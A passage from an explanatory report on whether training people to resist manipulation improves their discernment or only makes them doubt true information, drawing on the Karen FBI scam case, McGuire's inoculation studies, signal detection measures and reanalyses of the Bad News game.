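# How training against manipulation affects trust in truthful information and honest AI

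## What resistance training is and how it could do harm

Resistance training is any lesson, game, video, tip or warning that aims to make people harder to mislead or manipulate. Its best-known theory dates from the early 1960s, when psychologists asked how people could hold on to their beliefs under attack. Schools, employers and police forces now use such training against false news and fraud, and newer versions deal with manipulative AI systems. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them relevant reasons, although philosophers disagree about which cases count. The training is meant to help people reject false and manipulative messages, but it could also lead them to reject true and honest ones, such as accurate news, correct advice from an AI system or a genuine offer of help.

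WMAR-2 News' *The FBI is calling* describes a fraud case from Baltimore that illustrates the harm that error can do. A woman who gave only the name Karen met a scammer on a Korean messaging app. After several weeks of chat, she put $2,000 into what looked like a cryptocurrency investment. The balance on her screen grew, and she sent more. The FBI noticed the activity and emailed her to say it thought someone was scamming her, but she took the email itself for a scam. By her own estimate, she eventually invested perhaps more than $3 million. KOAA's *Crypto balances skyrocketed, but cashing out was impossible* reports that she lost everything.

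Karen's reaction was in line with official advice. In a public warning, the FBI (2022) had told people to be wary of any unsolicited call, especially from someone claiming to be from the FBI. In a later announcement about criminals who impersonate its staff, the FBI also told people to be wary of online content that stirs up anger, fear or disbelief. An unexpected email from the FBI about a thief and one's savings fits both warnings. Karen made both possible mistakes by trusting a stranger who was lying and doubting an agency that was telling the truth. Neither news report mentions any training, and she may never have seen the FBI's advice, so the case shows the harm that doubting a true warning can do but not what caused her to doubt it.

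The email was part of Operation Level Up, in which the FBI looks for people who are being defrauded and contacts them. Such warnings can only help people who believe them, and about 76 percent of the first 5,000 or so victims had not realized they were being defrauded. By April 2026, the FBI had notified almost 9,000 victims and saved them an estimated $562 million, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests*.

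### From inoculation to prebunking

The idea behind much resistance training comes from the psychologist William McGuire. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) assumed that people avoid arguments against what they believe. Someone who has never heard a belief challenged will hold it confidently but defend it badly, much as a person raised in a germ-free environment has no defense against a virus. The remedy, inoculation, is to warn people of an attempt to change their minds and show them a weakened, refuted example before they meet the real one.

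McGuire tested this on "cultural truisms", beliefs that hardly anyone around the participants questioned, such as the belief that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. The 168 participants were students who thought they were helping to develop a test of analytic ability. They read passages of about 600 words. A supportive defense gave two arguments for the belief, while a refutational defense mentioned two arguments against it and refuted both. The attack then developed two counterarguments at full strength, either the ones the students had seen refuted or new ones. The students then rated their belief on a 15-point scale.

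| What the students read | Mean belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Supportive defense, then attack | 10.54 |
| Refutational defense, then attack with the same arguments | 12.16 |
| Refutational defense, then attack with new arguments | 9.96 |
| Both defenses, then attack with new arguments | 11.25 |

Refutation alone protected the belief almost completely against the arguments it had covered, but it gave no protection against new ones. Two earlier experiments had found broader protection, but they left two days or a week between defense and attack, and McGuire suspected that people need that time to gather their own reasons.

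The basic effect has held up. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment in the series with 679 Dutch students, who faced the attack two to seven days after the defense. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, compared with 2.22 among those who had read nothing and 2.40 among those who had read only supporting arguments. On one of the two topics, the value of antibiotics, inoculated students did not differ reliably from those who had read nothing.

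Researchers now usually divide the treatment into a threat, which makes people aware that their belief is open to attack, and a refutation, which gives them a way to answer the attack. An explicit forewarning can supply the threat. Wood and Quinn (2003) point out in *Forewarned and forearmed* that psychologists take the effect of forewarning so much for granted that they typically conceal the coming appeal from participants in persuasion experiments. Public health campaigns rely on the same effect when they prepare teenagers to "say no" to drugs and cigarettes.

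The procedure does not require the protected belief to be true. McGuire's truisms included the claim that everyone should have a chest X-ray each year to catch tuberculosis. When Fransen and colleagues tested the original truisms on students six decades later, average belief ranged from 6.25 to 11.73 on the same scale, too low for any of them to count as a truism. A successful inoculation in 1961 would have made students slower to give up those beliefs, however good the arguments against them were. Reading the refutation may also slightly weaken the belief it is meant to protect. Among McGuire's students who faced no attack, those who had read the refutation scored 11.30, while those who had read nothing scored 12.44. The Dutch students showed a much smaller gap in the same direction (12.91 against 13.13). Neither difference was statistically reliable, but neither study gives grounds for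 assuming that people will hold a true belief just as firmly after reading about attacks on it.

Most prebunking today teaches people to recognize manipulation techniques, such as frightening language or fake experts, without addressing particular claims. Fransen and colleagues argue that this involves a different psychological process from McGuire's inoculation, although the two terms are often used interchangeably. McGuire's method gives people reasons for a belief they already hold, whereas technique training gives them reasons to think a message is manipulative. They may recognize a message as misleading and still absorb some of its claims.

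Teaching people to recognize manipulation techniques is appealing because nobody can prepare a refutation for every future falsehood. But lessons that apply so broadly can also make people distrust true messages. Inoculating someone against an argument about vaccines is unlikely to affect how they respond to a flood warning, but teaching them that fear is a sign of manipulation could make them distrust the warning.

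### The main kinds of training

Current programs vary a good deal in length and in how much they try to teach.

- Games usually cast the player as someone who spreads false news. The player learns the techniques by using them on an imaginary audience.
- Inoculation videos are short clips that name a technique, warn viewers about it and show a harmless example. They ask less of people than games do, and a platform can show them as advertisements.
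- Tip lists are the briefest form of media literacy, which means teaching people how to judge sources and claims. Fraud prevention uses them as well. The University of Iowa's *Pause before you open that urgent email* (2026), for example, teaches staff and students to recognize the usual script of a scam.
- Accuracy prompts are short reminders to consider whether a claim is true. They teach no new skill and assume that people already have one they are failing to use.
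- Warnings about AI appear before or during a conversation with a chatbot. They may tell the user that the system makes mistakes, or that it may be trying to persuade.

Even within one of these formats, the advice can differ. WSB-TV, an Atlanta station, passed on the tip to "always be suspicious" of unsolicited calls, texts and emails, and Rio Linda Online carried FBI advice never to be afraid to hang up on an unsolicited caller. Of the three outlets, only WMAR-2 News gave advice that offers a genuine agent a way to get through, telling its audience to call the local field office to verify a caller who claims to be from the FBI.

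Something like that happened by accident in Aurora, Colorado, where a resident named Thom Graham received a text ordering him to evacuate. Graham saw no smoke and heard no sirens, so he decided the text was a scam and reported it to the police, who told him it was real. 9NEWS's *Aurora evacuation alert left out enough details* explains that the alert didn't describe the emergency or tell people where to go, because staff had not used the prepared template. Graham's doubt was reasonable given what the message contained. Senders, too, can cause people to doubt true messages.

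### Three possible results

Resistance training can have three results. It may improve discernment, which is the ability to tell true from false or honest from manipulative, regardless of how trusting a person is in general. It may produce blanket skepticism, making people more inclined to reject everything without improving their discernment. Or it may make no lasting difference, because people learned nothing or forgot what they learned.

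Suppose that before a lesson people accept 70 of every 100 true headlines and 40 of every 100 false ones. If they accept 75 true and 25 false afterwards, their discernment has improved. If they accept 55 true and 25 false, they have become more suspicious of all headlines, and the gap between true and false is still 30 points. An evaluation that used only false headlines would show the same fall, from 40 to 25, in both cases. Researchers separate discernment from general suspicion with two measures from signal detection theory, d′ for discernment and c for the general tendency to reject.

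Real interventions can also mix the two. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), an experiment on fake emails that try to steal passwords or data, reports that making people inspect a link before opening it cut the rate of successful phishing from 74.5 to 35.0 percent. The share of legitimate emails that people dealt with also fell, from 90.6 to 82.1 percent. The inspection step was a safeguard built into the task, not a lesson, but the results show why both columns matter.

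Resistance training can have little effect. Witts reports in *Phishing Training Falls Short* that eight months of phishing training reduced failures by just 1.7 percent in a trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. That figure covers only fake emails, so it doesn't measure whether employees also became slower to trust real ones.

### Why doubting true information matters

The largest body of evidence on news suggests that people are not far too gullible to begin with. If they were, blanket skepticism would be less of a concern, because some extra doubt would correct more errors than it caused. The evidence comes from *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), which pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. The analysis required a neutral control condition, so it describes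 how people judge news without any training.

Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news (d = 1.12, where d is the difference in standard deviations). Pfänder and Altay then compared how much people believed false news with how much they doubted true news. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a perfect judge would give every false item 0 and every true item 1, the unweighted averages were 0.36 for false news and 0.60 for true news. People were therefore off by 0.36 on false items and 0.40 on true ones. In the full analysis, the difference between these errors was small but clear (d = 0.32). In the studies with individual data, about 59 percent of participants doubted true news more than they believed false news, and 35 percent did the reverse.

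Politics explains part of the pattern. Participants were markedly too skeptical of headlines that favored the other side, but showed no reliable bias toward belief or disbelief when headlines favored their own. They could tell true from false about equally well in both cases. The John Templeton Foundation, summarizing work by Bertram Gawronski, Lea Nahon and Nyx Ng, similarly reports that partisan bias leads people to doubt unwelcome truths more often than to believe welcome falsehoods. General lessons in suspicion seem poorly suited to this problem, since people would find it easiest to dismiss the true news they already resist.

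Pfänder and Altay also point out that people see far more true news than false news. Even if people rejected true items and accepted false ones at the same rate, most of their mistakes would be rejections of true items. A lesson that raised doubt about both equally could therefore leave their beliefs less accurate overall. Pfänder and Altay recommend that anyone testing an intervention measure its effect on true as well as false news.

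The tilt towards doubt depends heavily on which headlines researchers choose. The vast majority of the studies took their false items from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. Three papers instead used headlines collected automatically as media outlets published them. Their 10,170 participants, all in the United States, were worse at telling true from false and erred towards believing too much. One likely reason is that fact-checked falsehoods are easier to spot than ordinary dubious news. Nearly all the studies were also online surveys, and asking people to rate accuracy may make them more careful than they are when scrolling through a feed.

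People may be less skeptical in conversation than when they read headlines. Pfänder and Altay cite research on interpersonal communication in which people tend to accept what others tell them by default, perhaps because most of it is true. Someone may therefore be too skeptical of headlines and too trusting of a friendly stranger on a messaging app. Making that person more suspicious of everything would help them with the stranger but worsen their judgement of headlines.

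## Telling better judgement apart from greater suspicion

Researchers use signal detection theory to separate discernment from general suspicion. The theory grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, and psychologists have since applied it to hearing, memory, lie detection and jury decisions. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, illustrate the problem it solves with an example from radiology. In 1949, the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Part of the reason was that some needed less evidence than others before they called an image abnormal, so two radiologists could disagree even if they were equally good at reading X-rays.

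### Two curves and a threshold

Suppose a reader rates how manipulative each message seems, on a scale from "surely honest" to "surely manipulative". Manipulative messages tend to score higher than honest ones, but the two groups overlap, since a clumsy email from a real bank can seem more manipulative than a polished scam. The reader sets a threshold and rejects every message that scores above it.

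The hit rate, H, is the share of manipulative messages that a reader rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of honest messages they reject. Lowering the threshold for rejecting a message raises both rates. To catch more manipulation while rejecting fewer honest messages, the reader has to get better at telling the two kinds of message apart.

The theory has one measure for discernment and another for the position of the threshold:

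d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84 percent lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1. Any common spreadsheet can compute z.

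Suppose a person rejects 60 percent of manipulative messages and 20 percent of honest ones. Because 20 percent of honest messages fall beyond the person's threshold for rejection, the threshold must be 0.842 standard deviations above the average honest message. Because 60 percent of manipulative messages fall beyond it, it must be 0.253 standard deviations below the average manipulative message. The distance between the two averages, d′, is therefore 1.095 standard deviations. If d′ were zero, the person could not tell the two kinds of message apart.

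The other measure, c, is the distance from the threshold to the point midway between the two averages. When c is zero, the person rejects honest messages at the same rate as they accept manipulative ones. In this example c is 0.29, so the person leans towards accepting messages. A lower c means more suspicion.

Now suppose that training raises the hit rate from 0.60 to 0.75 but also raises the false-alarm rate from 0.20 to about 0.34. The training would look successful if only the hit rate were reported. But d′ is still about 1.10, while c has fallen from 0.29 to −0.13, so the person catches more manipulation only by rejecting more of everything. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 0.20, d′ would have risen to 1.52, and the training would have improved discernment.

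*Resistance training* research often uses the opposite convention, treating true news as the signal, so that a hit means accepting a true item. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), a preregistered plan for a meta-analysis, uses this convention, and in it a higher c means more skepticism. Switching conventions leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so the training in the example would move c from −0.29 to 0.13. Stanislaw and Todorov add that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula, which also reverses the sign of c. Interpreting a reported rise or fall in c therefore requires knowing which kind of message counts as the signal and which sign the formula has.

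### The ROC curve

At a fixed level of discernment, a person's hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) both change with the threshold. Plotting H against F for every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For someone who can't tell manipulative messages from honest ones, the curve is a straight diagonal, because any rise in H brings an equal rise in F. Better discernment bends the curve towards the top left corner, where the person would reject every manipulative message and no honest ones. Training that only increases suspicion moves a person along the same curve, while training that improves discernment moves them to a higher one.

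The area under the curve sums up discernment in one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* shows mathematically that this number is the probability that a person who sees one manipulative and one honest message side by side will correctly pick the manipulative one. In the example, the area is about 0.78 both before and after the training.

Researchers can draw the curve from ratings. If participants rate messages from 1 (surely honest) to 7 (surely manipulative), the researcher first counts only the 7s as rejections and calculates H and F. Counting the 6s as well gives a second pair, and continuing down to the 2s gives six points to connect. This takes more work than calculating d′ from yes-or-no answers but requires fewer assumptions. The formula for d′ assumes that impressions of honest and manipulative messages both follow bell curves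 with the same spread. If they don't, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved, and researchers can't check the assumption from yes-or-no answers.

### What extra suspicion costs

Signal detection measures show what has changed in a person's judgement, but whether the change helps depends on the base rate, which is the share of messages that are manipulative. If the person in the example receives 1,000 messages and 50 are manipulative, the base rate is 5 percent.

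| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative messages rejected | 30 | 37.5 |
| Manipulative messages accepted | 20 | 12.5 |
| Honest messages rejected | 190 | about 320 |
| Honest messages accepted | 760 | about 630 |

After the training, people catch 7.5 more manipulative messages but also reject about 130 more honest ones. The training therefore helps overall only if accepting a manipulative message does more than 17 times as much harm as rejecting an honest one. That might well be true of emails from strangers, where a miss can mean losing one's savings and a false alarm usually means ignoring an advertisement. It seems much less likely for news headlines. Even with fraud, the harm from a false alarm varies enormously. When Karen took the FBI's email for a scam, doing so may have harmed her as much as trusting the scammer in the first place.

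The same training would look harmless in a typical experiment. If half of the 1,000 messages were manipulative, it would catch 75 more of them and reject about 69 more honest ones. The share of correct answers would rise from 70 to just under 71 percent. An evaluator could truthfully report a small gain in accuracy, even though the same training would raise the number of mistakes from 210 to about 333 if only 5 percent of the messages were manipulative.

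### Where the threshold should be

The best threshold follows from comparing the expected cost of rejecting a message with that of accepting it. Rejecting is a mistake only if the message is honest, so its expected cost is the probability that the message is honest times the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of accepting is the probability that the message is manipulative times the cost of a miss. Rejecting is therefore the better choice when

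probability manipulative / probability honest > cost of false alarm / cost of miss

Both probabilities take account of the impression that the message has made. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left are the product of two things. One is the odds before reading, p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often manipulative messages make that impression than honest ones do. Dividing both sides by the odds before reading gives the rule: reject when

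likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of false alarm / cost of miss)

At a base rate of 5 percent, (1 − p)/p is 19. If both mistakes are equally bad, a person should reject a message only when the impression it makes is more than 19 times as common among manipulative messages as among honest ones. For someone whose d′ is 1.10, hardly any message meets that standard. With the best threshold, this person would trust almost every message, rejecting fewer than one of the 50 manipulative messages and fewer than one of the 950 honest ones.

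The answer changes if misses do more harm than false alarms. The person's threshold before training is best if a miss does about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the threshold after training is best if it does about 22 times as much. Greater suspicion is therefore sometimes an improvement, even if discernment stays the same. Better discernment helps more reliably. With a d′ of 2, and with misses and false alarms equally harmful, the best threshold would catch about 16 of the 50 manipulative messages while rejecting only about six honest ones.

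The rarity of false news is a strong reason not to make people more suspicious of news in general. In *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) used simulations to argue that, because false news is so rare, reducing belief in it can do little for the overall quality of information compared with raising trust in reliable sources. In an appendix, *Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information*, they estimate that participants in experiments accept about 60 percent of true news and 30 percent of fake news. At those rates, someone shown 1,000 items, 50 of them fake, would reject 380 true items and accept 15 fake ones. Raising the acceptance of true news to 62 percent would correct 19 of these mistakes, while ending belief in fake news altogether would correct 15.

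That calculation counts every mistake as equally serious, but believing some false health claims is plainly worse than making other mistakes. It also assumes that people accept news at the same rates in daily life as in experiments, and they may not. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports an experiment, later repeated with incentives, in which participants saw feeds of mostly true or mostly false headlines. They made more mistakes, and made them faster, on whichever kind was rarer. Someone used to mostly true news may therefore be less skeptical than participants in an experiment where half the items are false.

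Landy notes, however, that when one kind of case becomes more common, or one kind of mistake more harmful, people usually move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. Airport baggage screeners have a particularly hard task because bombs are very rare, which favors a high threshold, but missing one would be a disaster, which favors a low one. Anyone trying to spot a scam among ordinary messages has much the same problem. A training session full of manipulative examples could make this problem worse if people carried a threshold suited to the session into daily life.

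### What an experiment has to measure

An experiment that tests people only on false or manipulative items yields only a hit rate, which isn't enough to estimate both unknowns in signal detection theory, discernment and threshold. A hit rate of 0.75 could come from the person in the example, whose d′ is 1.10, or from someone with no discernment who rejects three quarters of all messages at random.

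This mistake occurs in published work. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) discusses an experiment on YouTube in which some people watched a short video about a manipulation technique, such as presenting a false choice between two options. Later, they and a group who had not watched the video saw a statement that used the technique and had to pick its name from a list. The viewers did better, but nobody saw a statement free of manipulation, so the experiment could not show whether viewers had also begun to see the technique where it was absent.

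*How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that studies measuring only belief in false content also rest on a poor standard for how people should judge information. They treat belief in true content as unimportant. But someone who doubts a true report that a vaccine works may falsely believe that it doesn't. A treatment could also appear to succeed in such a study while doing more harm than good, because it reduces belief in true and false content alike.

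To tell better judgement apart from greater suspicion, researchers should show participants a mix of true and false items. The main outcome should be discernment, meaning how much more people believe true items than false ones. Researchers should then look at true and false items separately to see where any change came from, because two treatments can improve discernment equally while having opposite effects on trust. One might raise belief in true news a lot and in false news a little, while the other reduces belief in false news a lot and in true news a little.

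Guay and colleagues also ask researchers to state in advance how much weight each kind of mistake should carry. Equal weighting is a judgement about base rates and how much harm each mistake does. In the 1,000-message example, one percentage point on the false-alarm rate affects 9.5 messages, whereas one point on the hit rate affects only 0.5. Guay and colleagues suggest that true content might deserve more weight because it is much more common. They accept that a researcher can design a study solely to reduce belief in a falsehood, whatever happens to belief in true items, provided that aim is explicit.

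### Why difference scores can mislead

Guay and colleagues note that researchers typically calculate discernment by subtracting the average rating of false items from the average rating of true ones, and they base their own framework on that difference. Higham and colleagues recommend against this measure because a rating reflects both what people think of an item and how they use the scale, and subtracting the averages doesn't remove the effect of scale use.

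Higham ran into this when marking student essays. In Canada, the average undergraduate mark was about 70 percent. After moving to Britain, where 70 percent is a first-class mark, Higham used the Canadian standard on the first batch of essays and then had to mark them again, aiming for an average of about 62. Higham's opinion of the essays hadn't changed, but the same opinion now went with a lower mark.

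To show how far this can distort a result, Higham and colleagues modeled people rating true and false news on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is the most truthful. The modeled people had the same discernment, with the two kinds of news one standard deviation apart, and differed only in how they used the scale.

| How people use the scale | Average for true news | Average for false news | Difference |
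|---|---|---|---|
| All seven ratings, no general lean | 4.499 | 3.501 | 0.997 |
| Reluctant to give high ratings | 2.748 | 1.564 | 1.184 |
| Mostly 1s and 7s, no general lean | 5.090 | 2.910 | 2.180 |

The skeptical raters appear to have better discernment than the first group, but they differ only in giving high ratings less often. A lesson that caused only that shift would appear to have improved judgement. Giving extreme ratings more than doubles the discernment score without any added suspicion. The area under the ROC curve, by contrast, varied by only 0.019 across the three patterns.

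Comparing percentages has a similar weakness. In the worked example, the gap between the hit and false-alarm rates is 40 points before training and about 41 after, so comparing them gives nearly the right answer. But a very trusting person with the same d′, who rejects only 2 percent of honest messages, would reject about 17 percent of manipulative ones. With a gap of only 15 points, this person would seem to have much worse judgement than the others. The gap is a fair guide when both rates are near the middle of the range, but a poor one when they are near 0 or 100 percent.

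The choice of measure has changed conclusions about real training. When Higham and colleagues used signal detection analysis to reanalyze one experiment on *Bad News*, a game in which players spread fake news, the apparent gain in discernment disappeared and only greater skepticism remained. But Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) applied signal detection analysis to 33 experiments in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* and found that games and videos did improve discernment.

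Guay and colleagues' advice on design still holds despite this criticism. Researchers need both true and false items and should examine them separately, but they should calculate discernment from the ROC curve, or with d′ where its assumptions hold. They also need enough items of each kind. The *Bad News* experiment used seven fake posts and only two true ones. If participants had only accepted or rejected each post, an individual's false-alarm rate could only have been 0, 50 or 100 percent. Since z is infinite at 0 and 100 percent, d′ would often have been impossible to calculate without an adjustment. Stanislaw and Todorov describe several adjustments, such as adding half a response to the counts, but none provides information about how a person would have judged other true posts.

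Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, add a third quantity, myside bias, a tendency to demand less evidence for claims that fit one's own views. They measure it as the difference between c for unwelcome claims and c for welcome ones. A single c for all items could miss a harmful change. If a lesson made people more suspicious of the other side's news and more trusting of their own side's, the two shifts could cancel out in the average.

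Gawronski and colleagues also disagree with making discernment the main target of every intervention. Some people accept falsehoods because their threshold for accepting claims is too low or because they favor their own side, and training could help them without raising discernment (d′). But they say no intervention should reduce discernment. In a study they cite, American Democrats and Republicans distinguished true from false political claims well when asked whether the claims were true. When asked which claims they would share, the same people set a much higher threshold but distinguished true from false no better than chance.

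### True, reliable or manipulative

Studies of resistance training ask participants different questions, so the answers can't be treated as equivalent. Many ask whether a headline is true or accurate, but the *Bad News* experiment asked how reliable each post was, and the YouTube experiment asked people to name a manipulation technique.

The difference between falsehood and manipulation is clearest when someone misleads people without saying anything false. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (2023) uses the term "paltering" for misinformation that falls short of literal falsity. A seller who truthfully says that a car passed its last inspection, while concealing that the engine has since failed, is paltering. A statement can also be false without being manipulative, as when a neighbor passes on the wrong time for a meeting in good faith.

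Reliability is different again, because it concerns how much confidence the source and the available evidence deserve. The city's evacuation text to Thom Graham in Aurora was true and was not meant to manipulate anyone, but it left out so much that a reader could sensibly have rated it unreliable. A researcher who treated every low reliability rating of a true message as an error would count that caution as poor judgement.

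What counts as a hit therefore depends on the question participants are asked. Rejecting the car seller's statement counts as a false alarm in a study of truth but a hit in a study of manipulation. A high d′ on one question does not guarantee a high d′ on the other. If people become better at recognizing manipulation techniques, researchers still have to ask them about true messages, including some that use the same techniques, to find out whether they have started to disbelieve those messages too.

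## Fake-news games and inoculation videos

Researchers disagree about whether training people to resist manipulation improves their judgement or only makes them suspicious, and much of the dispute concerns *Bad News*, a game in which players spread fake news. More than a million people have played it, and it is available in over 20 languages. Since 2023, researchers have used signal detection theory to analyse experiments on the game, many of them run by its developers, and have reached opposite conclusions.

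### What players and viewers learn

In *Bad News*, a browser game that takes about 15 minutes, the player tries to gain online followers and credibility by deceiving people. The game shows posts that look like tweets, and the player chooses what to do next. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham) explains that the game rewards players for using a manipulation technique and encourages them to try it if they hold back. Players can earn six badges, one for each technique: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, impersonating people through fake accounts, spreading conspiracy theories, and trolling, which means provoking outrage.

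The developers hoped that working with weakened examples of these techniques would act as a "broad-spectrum vaccine against misinformation". Seabrooke and colleagues suggest three reasons why the game might not improve discernment. Players spend their time producing falsehoods, so they get little practice recognizing accurate news. Some of the techniques may not be unique to false news, since reputable newspapers can publish highly polarized coverage. The game also teaches explicit rules, whereas people seem to judge headlines largely by feel. In one experiment, untrained participants told true headlines from false ones better than chance, even though they said they judged most of them by guessing or intuition.

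The best-known set of inoculation videos has five short clips, each about one manipulation technique, such as emotional language or false choices. The examples are fictitious and humorous, and they avoid politics so that viewers don't become defensive about their own side. In five experiments with 5,416 Americans, one for each clip, viewers became better at spotting manipulation and more confident that they could do so. A sixth experiment, with 1,068 people, tested the emotional-language clip again. The researchers then ran clips as YouTube advertisements aimed at people who watched US political news. Higham and colleagues criticized this YouTube experiment because nobody in it saw a statement free of manipulation.

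### The 2023 reanalysis

In the first evaluation of *Bad News*, published in 2019, about 14,000 online players rated the reliability of several headlines before and after playing. Their ratings of the false headlines fell, and the developers took this as preliminary evidence that the game worked. Later experiments reported similar results, and some added a control group that played Tetris.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed data from five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. It used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well players distinguished true from fake news. Where the true and fake items were comparable, neither game improved this ability, and players became more likely to rate any item as false.

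Seabrooke and colleagues later listed the results of 14 experiments on *Bad News* that researchers had analyzed in this way. Five appear below. The figures are changes from before the game to after it, in standard deviations (d).

| Experiment | Participants | Gain in discernment | Shift towards rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluation, 2019 | about 14,200 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Controlled experiment, 2020 | 198 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
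| Controlled experiment, 2021 | 110 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Falsehoods that had gone viral, 2022 | 1,216 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Indian universities, 2023 | 1,002 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

In the two controlled experiments, the figures are for people who played *Bad News*. All five experiments in the table show a statistically reliable shift towards rejection, but only the first and last show a statistically reliable gain in discernment.

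*Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) reported that the game made players more resistant to real misinformation that had spread on social media. Players did trust those posts less afterwards. But the ROC analysis of the same data found almost no gain in discernment, which means they also came to trust accurate posts less.

Added suspicion could explain the gain in the first evaluation more simply than better judgement. The true headlines in that test had received so much media coverage that players rated them close to the top of the scale before playing. Someone who is certain that a report is true will probably keep saying so even after becoming more suspicious in general. Added suspicion would then lower only the ratings of the false headlines, which the researchers had made up, and would look like improved discernment.

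"Suspicion" could also mean two things here, and either would lower the ratings in the same way. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that players may have raised their threshold, demanding more evidence before calling an item true. Alternatively, they may have kept the same threshold but found every item, true or false, less convincing.

In a supplement to one of their papers, some of the game's developers reported that 58 players' average rating of true news fell from 5.71 to 5.30 after the game (Maertens et al., 2020). They said the measure had too few items to be reliable and pointed to a related study in which ratings of true news had risen. They may well be right, but a test with too few true items to show a fall in trust can't show that trust held up either.

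### A test with more true posts

In 2022, four teams of psychology undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the controlled experiment from 2020. They used 24 false tweets and eight true ones, up from 18 and three in the original. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) explain in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* that they wanted enough true tweets to detect a difference but worried that a much more even mix might weaken the game's effect. The 353 participants, also students, rated the tweets, played either *Bad News* or Tetris, and then rated the same tweets again.

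All four teams reproduced the original finding that belief in the false tweets fell more among people who played *Bad News* than among those who played Tetris. The difference was between 0.56 and 1.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original experiment.

However, the players' belief in the true tweets fell almost as much. Across the four teams, the drop was 0.58 standard deviations for false tweets and 0.51 for true ones. In two teams, it was slightly larger for the true tweets. Only one team found a reliably larger drop for false tweets, and only just (p = 0.04). The game had no detectable effect on the area under the ROC curve. A Bayesian comparison of the two groups after play favored no difference over some difference by about eight to one.

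The Tetris players also became slightly more suspicious the second time they rated the tweets (d = 0.22). Reading a list of mostly false posts twice may itself cause some distrust, so experiments without a control group probably overstate how much distrust the game causes.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* acknowledges in its discussion that the choice of tweets can also create or hide an effect. If the false tweets in a test look believable at first and the true ones already look doubtful, ratings of the false tweets have further to fall. A player who merely becomes more suspicious will then mark down the false tweets more than the true ones and appear to have gained discernment. If both kinds look believable at first, the same suspicion will lower both sets of ratings, making it recognizable as suspicion rather than discernment.

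Some later tests of games have not covered true information. *How to "inoculate" against multimodal misinformation* tests *Cat Park*, a game about misleading images, but leaves the game's influence on judgements of real information to future work.

### What happens when the headlines swap places

The largest gain in the table comes from an experiment by Iyengar and colleagues at Indian universities. Participants rated eight Indian headlines before playing *Bad News* and eight different ones afterwards. Each set contained two true headlines and six false ones, and everyone saw the two sets in the same order. If true and false headlines were easier to tell apart in the second set, discernment would have seemed to rise even if the game had taught participants nothing.

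Researchers usually counterbalance the sets, giving half of the participants the reverse order so that any difference in difficulty cancels out. Seabrooke and colleagues did this when they repeated the experiment with the same headlines and 150 Indian nationals. The area under the ROC curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. General suspicion did not change reliably either.

The new data don't support the explanation that the order of the headlines produced the original gain. If an easier second set had been responsible, the 74 people who saw the headlines in the original order should have shown the gain again, and they did not. Instead, there was weak evidence that they became somewhat more suspicious. Suspicion hardly changed among the 76 people who saw the sets in reverse order.

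The two experiments differed in other ways that might matter. Iyengar and colleagues recruited through affiliated colleges, whereas Seabrooke and colleagues used Prolific, a website where people take part in studies. The headlines were also older by the second experiment. Seabrooke and colleagues had planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. Neither experiment had a control group. The second experiment's results cast doubt on the large gain but don't show what caused it.

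Other counterbalanced experiments on the list show more clearly how much the choice of headlines matters. In a 2021 experiment with 480 players, the shift towards rejecting everything was 0.39 standard deviations on one set of headlines and 0.07 on the other. In a 2022 experiment with 968 players, the shifts were 0.19 and −0.08. If either experiment had used only the second set, it would have found no reliable increase in suspicion.

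### Pooled analyses

Combining many experiments should reduce the influence of any one set of headlines, but some of the largest reviews can't show whether people became more discerning or just more suspicious. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* covers 40 studies with 85,373 participants. Its two main outcomes are how credible people find misleading content and how likely they say they are to share it.

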